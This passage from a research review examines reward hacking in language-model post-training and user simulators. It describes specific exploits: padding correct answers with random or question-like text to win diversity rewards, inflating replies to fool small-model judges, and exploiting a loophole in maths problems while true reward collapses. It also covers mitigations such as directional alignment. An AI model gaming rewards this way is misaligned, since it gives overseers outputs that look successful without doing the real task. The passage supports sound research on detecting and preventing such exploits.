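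Rewards for variety have also led to shortcuts. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), a model solved school mathematics problems correctly and then added random text to make its answers look different. The researchers then scaled the variety reward by how closely the answer resembled the question, and the model switched to adding text superficially related to the question. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) caps the bonus and gives it only for correct solutions, but the correctness requirement would not have stopped this exploit, because the padded answers were correct. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) instead requires a minimum score from a reward model and penalises excessive length, the wrong language and stray formatting. Checking the whole answer addresses the padding, but it depends on a reward model that may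 be open to shortcuts of its own.

Models trained to simulate users also learn to exploit their judges. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained against a small language model as judge wrote overlong replies, repeated recent turns and put several alternative replies in parentheses. A reward based on length led to other exploits. These tricks worked less well on a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5, which supports the case for better proxies. But the researchers did not train models against that judge, so it is unknown which tricks such training would produce.

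A reward for ending a conversation can even discourage realistic early exits. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) rewards a simulated user for stopping once it has met all its goals and penalises stopping earlier. This prevents conversations from breaking off by accident, but it also penalises a simulated user that gives up in frustration.

Weighting action types equally would not produce realistic shoppers either. Suppose designers divide the reward for each type by its share of actions in *OPeRA*, so that a correct exit earns 28.2 and a correct click 1.16. On a page where 10% of people leave and the rest click the same button, leaving earns 2.8 on average and clicking 1.04. A policy that maximised this reward would always leave any such page where more than about 4% of people leave, so it would exit too often instead of too rarely. Rewarding a policy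 for matching how often people take each action overall would also fail, because it can earn full reward by leaving at random at the right rate.

The best candidate is a reward that compares probabilities page by page. One baseline in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) has the model write its reasoning, then rewards it with the average log-probability per token it assigns to what the real user said. Unlike an exact-match reward, this one falls on average if the policy stops leaving a page that a few people leave. It also avoids the search problem, because it scores the recorded exit even if the model never samples one.

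The baseline is limited because it is very close to imitation. It roughly maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the user's words, while SFT maximises that log-likelihood directly. As a side effect of the bound, the reward is highest when the model gives actions the same probabilities as humans do, whatever reasoning comes first, so a simulated shopper's stated reason would not help to predict whether the shopper leaves.

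Some proxies come with guarantees. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves that the optimal policy for its repaired reward earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. For a simulator, this guarantee is only as useful as the reference policy and the definition of true reward. If the reference policy never leaves the shop, another policy can match its performance without ever leaving either.

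*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) left a flawed proxy in place and changed the training. The model was given mathematics problems with a loophole that let it earn reward without solving them. Under ordinary training, the proxy reward neared 0.9 within about 50 steps. The true reward, measured without the loophole, peaked at 0.505 and fell to zero by the end of the second pass over the data.

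Other runs began with brief training on clean examples to find the main directions in which the model's parameters moved. Reward training could then change the parameters only along those directions. With five directions per weight matrix, the true reward was still 0.529 after two passes.

This preliminary result comes from one three-billion-parameter model and one kind of loophole, and the researchers say the method delays reward hacking. It still shows that a policy's behaviour depends both on the proxy and on how far and in which direction training moves the policy. Like SFT before reward training, the method needs examples of the right behaviour. Skalse and colleagues likewise suggest imitation as one alternative to maximising a reward. They also recommend using learned rewards only to train a policy in a controlled setting, and validating that policy before deployment.
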